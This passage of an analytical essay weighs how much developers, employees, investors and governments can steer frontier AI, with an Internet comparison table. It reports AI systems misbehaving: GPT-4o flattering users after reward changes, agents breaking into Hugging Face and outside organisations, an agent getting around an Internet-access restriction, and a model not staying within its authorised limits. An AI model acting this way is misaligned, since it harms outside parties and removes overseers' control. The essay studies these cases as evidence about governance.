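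The true delay could also be shorter than a model's lead. B might have been at 149 all along, or, without A, might have hired the engineers and rented the computers that A used. The delay could also be longer, because rivals learn from the leader's published methods, train on its models' answers and hurry their own releases to keep up. Without A, they might have moved more slowly from the beginning. Nobody can calculate these effects from the dates on which models took the lead.

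The comparison is a little easier for the United States as a whole. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from an American developer, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps of four to 14 months. If all the American companies had stopped, seven months would be a first guess at how long a Chinese company would have taken to match them. That guess is probably too low if Chinese developers learned much from American models.

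A company's choices about how its models behave may be harder to replace than its technical progress. Equally capable models can differ in how readily they flatter people, help with surveillance or refuse an order. If Askell and her colleagues had never written a constitution, another company would still have built a model as capable as Claude, but perhaps with different priorities. Claude's priorities will matter for long only if Anthropic carries them over to later models or persuades other developers to adopt them.

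### When training goes wrong

A developer can choose what the document says but cannot directly set how the model behaves. Training rewards whatever the graders score highly, so a model can learn a habit that raises its scores for reasons nobody intended.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, which hundreds of millions of people were using through ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and endorsed plainly bad ideas. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened another signal that limited flattery. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with some users. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

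Owning the whole company does not solve this problem. Musk had complained that Grok was too politically correct, and in July 2025 xAI gave it new instructions encouraging it to be blunt. Grok was soon praising Hitler on X. xAI apologised and removed the instructions. Musk had as much authority over a widely used AI model as one person is likely to have, but he got a result that neither he nor his customers wanted.

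The problem has persisted as models have become more capable. In September 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. An agent with access to a company's files and accounts could do serious damage if it behaved this way.

OpenAI deserves some credit for catching the problem before release, and its decision shows that a developer can block its own product. It also shows that one of the richest companies in the field had trained a model that did not behave as it wanted. Netscape did not foresee some of the consequences of cookies, but its browser stored and returned cookies as the engineers had specified. AI developers are just as uncertain about wider consequences, and often cannot be sure what the model itself will do.

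### Who decides inside a company

The phrase "a few companies" also does not specify who within them has the power. OpenAI's board appeared to have the final say in November 2023. The directors of its controlling non-profit had a duty to humanity rather than to investors, and four of them could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November they removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them.

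More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied its computers, offered to hire them. Many employees owned shares they expected to sell soon at a high price. Altman was chief executive again within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

The directors formally held a control point, but they needed employees and computers to use it. Like the operators who had followed Jon Postel, the employees could withdraw their cooperation. They used that power to restore an existing leader, which is little evidence that they could have made the company adopt a different plan.

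At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so neither the directors nor the other owners can remove him. Anthropic has a trust that can appoint a majority of its board. These arrangements determine who can change a company's promises, most of which nobody outside the company can enforce.

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its safety measures fell behind what its models could do. Its new policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that the world might be less safe if careful developers stopped and others continued. This replaceability argument may be correct, but it applies to almost any company in a close race, so it would give them all a reason to continue even if each would prefer that everyone stopped.

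In July 2026 employees of AI developers tried to influence their companies with an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. That month a group of OpenAI agents broke into the software company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. According to Axios, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, which had found that its own models had breached outside organisations, said on 31 August that it had paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

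On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay with almost the same title as the employees' letter, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

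The order of events does not show how much the letter contributed, because the break-ins alone gave managers a strong reason to slow down. A clearer sign of influence would be a company agreeing to a request to give up something valuable it had intended to keep, when its own accidents had not already given it a reason to do so.

In Yudkowsky's terms, letting in outside evaluators is a local step, because a company can do it alone. Coordinating the industry requires several rival companies to cooperate, and coordinating globally also requires governments. The companies made firm promises only about the local step.

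Later in September OpenAI paused again. The Press Trust of India reported that the company stopped training, testing and tool use "for our most capable models", with some exceptions, after an agent got around a restriction on its Internet access on 20 September. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. These pauses show that a developer can interrupt its own work quickly, but slowing the field would require others to stop as well.

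### Rivals, investors and governments

Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, less than a week after OpenAI's second pause became public. The announcement shows how small a gap one company's absence may leave for customers. It doesn't show how rivals respond to a pause, because Google must have done nearly all the work earlier. Zuckerberg had suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, though he said Meta had delayed one of its own models because of safety concerns.

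Investors have less direct control than Microsoft seemed to have in 2023, because a company with several wealthy backers can replace one of them. But a frontier developer needs investors' money for its next round of computers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 29 September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in new funding. Investors in a round that large expect rapid growth, so a developer that planned to stop for years would have trouble raising the money. Let's Encrypt could ignore this kind of pressure because its donors did not expect a return.

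Governments can overrule a developer or penalize it for refusing their demands. OpenAI had planned to end its non-profit's control over its business, but abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In February 2026 the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not let the military use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the military within about a day, and said it contained similar limits.

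That dispute is a good test of replaceability. Anthropic could withhold its own models but could not stop the military from buying another company's. If OpenAI's limits work as well as the ones Anthropic wanted, Anthropic may have helped establish a norm, at some loss to itself. If they are weaker, its refusal mostly changed which company supplied the military. Outsiders would need to see how the military uses the models to know which happened.

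In other cases, governments have asked developers to regulate themselves. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that the accord was voluntary and had no legal force. A day later Reuters reported that the US Federal Trade Commission, which can compel companies to hand over documents, was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers.

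Governments could do more than this, since training a frontier model takes large data centres and specialised chips that are hard to hide. Inspecting a few dozen such sites would be much easier than supervising every network on the Internet. A government acting alone would still face the problem Yudkowsky describes with slowing a technology down, because developers in other countries could continue.

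The comparison below separates a model's behaviour from the course of the whole field because developers have much more control over how their own models behave. It describes AI in late 2026. MacAskill's mechanisms could change the entries for reversibility and durability the most.

| | The Internet | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Consents needed | One for a browser default or WhatsApp's encryption, thousands for IPv6 | One company for its own model, several rivals and governments for the field |
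| Speed of deployment | Days for a software update, decades for a change to most networks | Minutes to days for an update to a hosted model, months for a new one |
| Replaceability | High for basic ideas such as packet switching, lower for details that lock in | Apparently high for capabilities, largely unknown for a model's values |
| Precision | Software usually follows its specification, but people use it in unexpected ways | Training can produce behaviour that nobody specified, and its wider effects are also uncertain |
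| Reversibility | Easy for a default, very hard once many organisations rely on a protocol | Easy for a hosted model, almost impossible for weights that people have downloaded |
| Durability | About 45 years so far for IPv4's address format | Months to a few years for most models, possibly far longer if AI comes to enforce laws or hold power |
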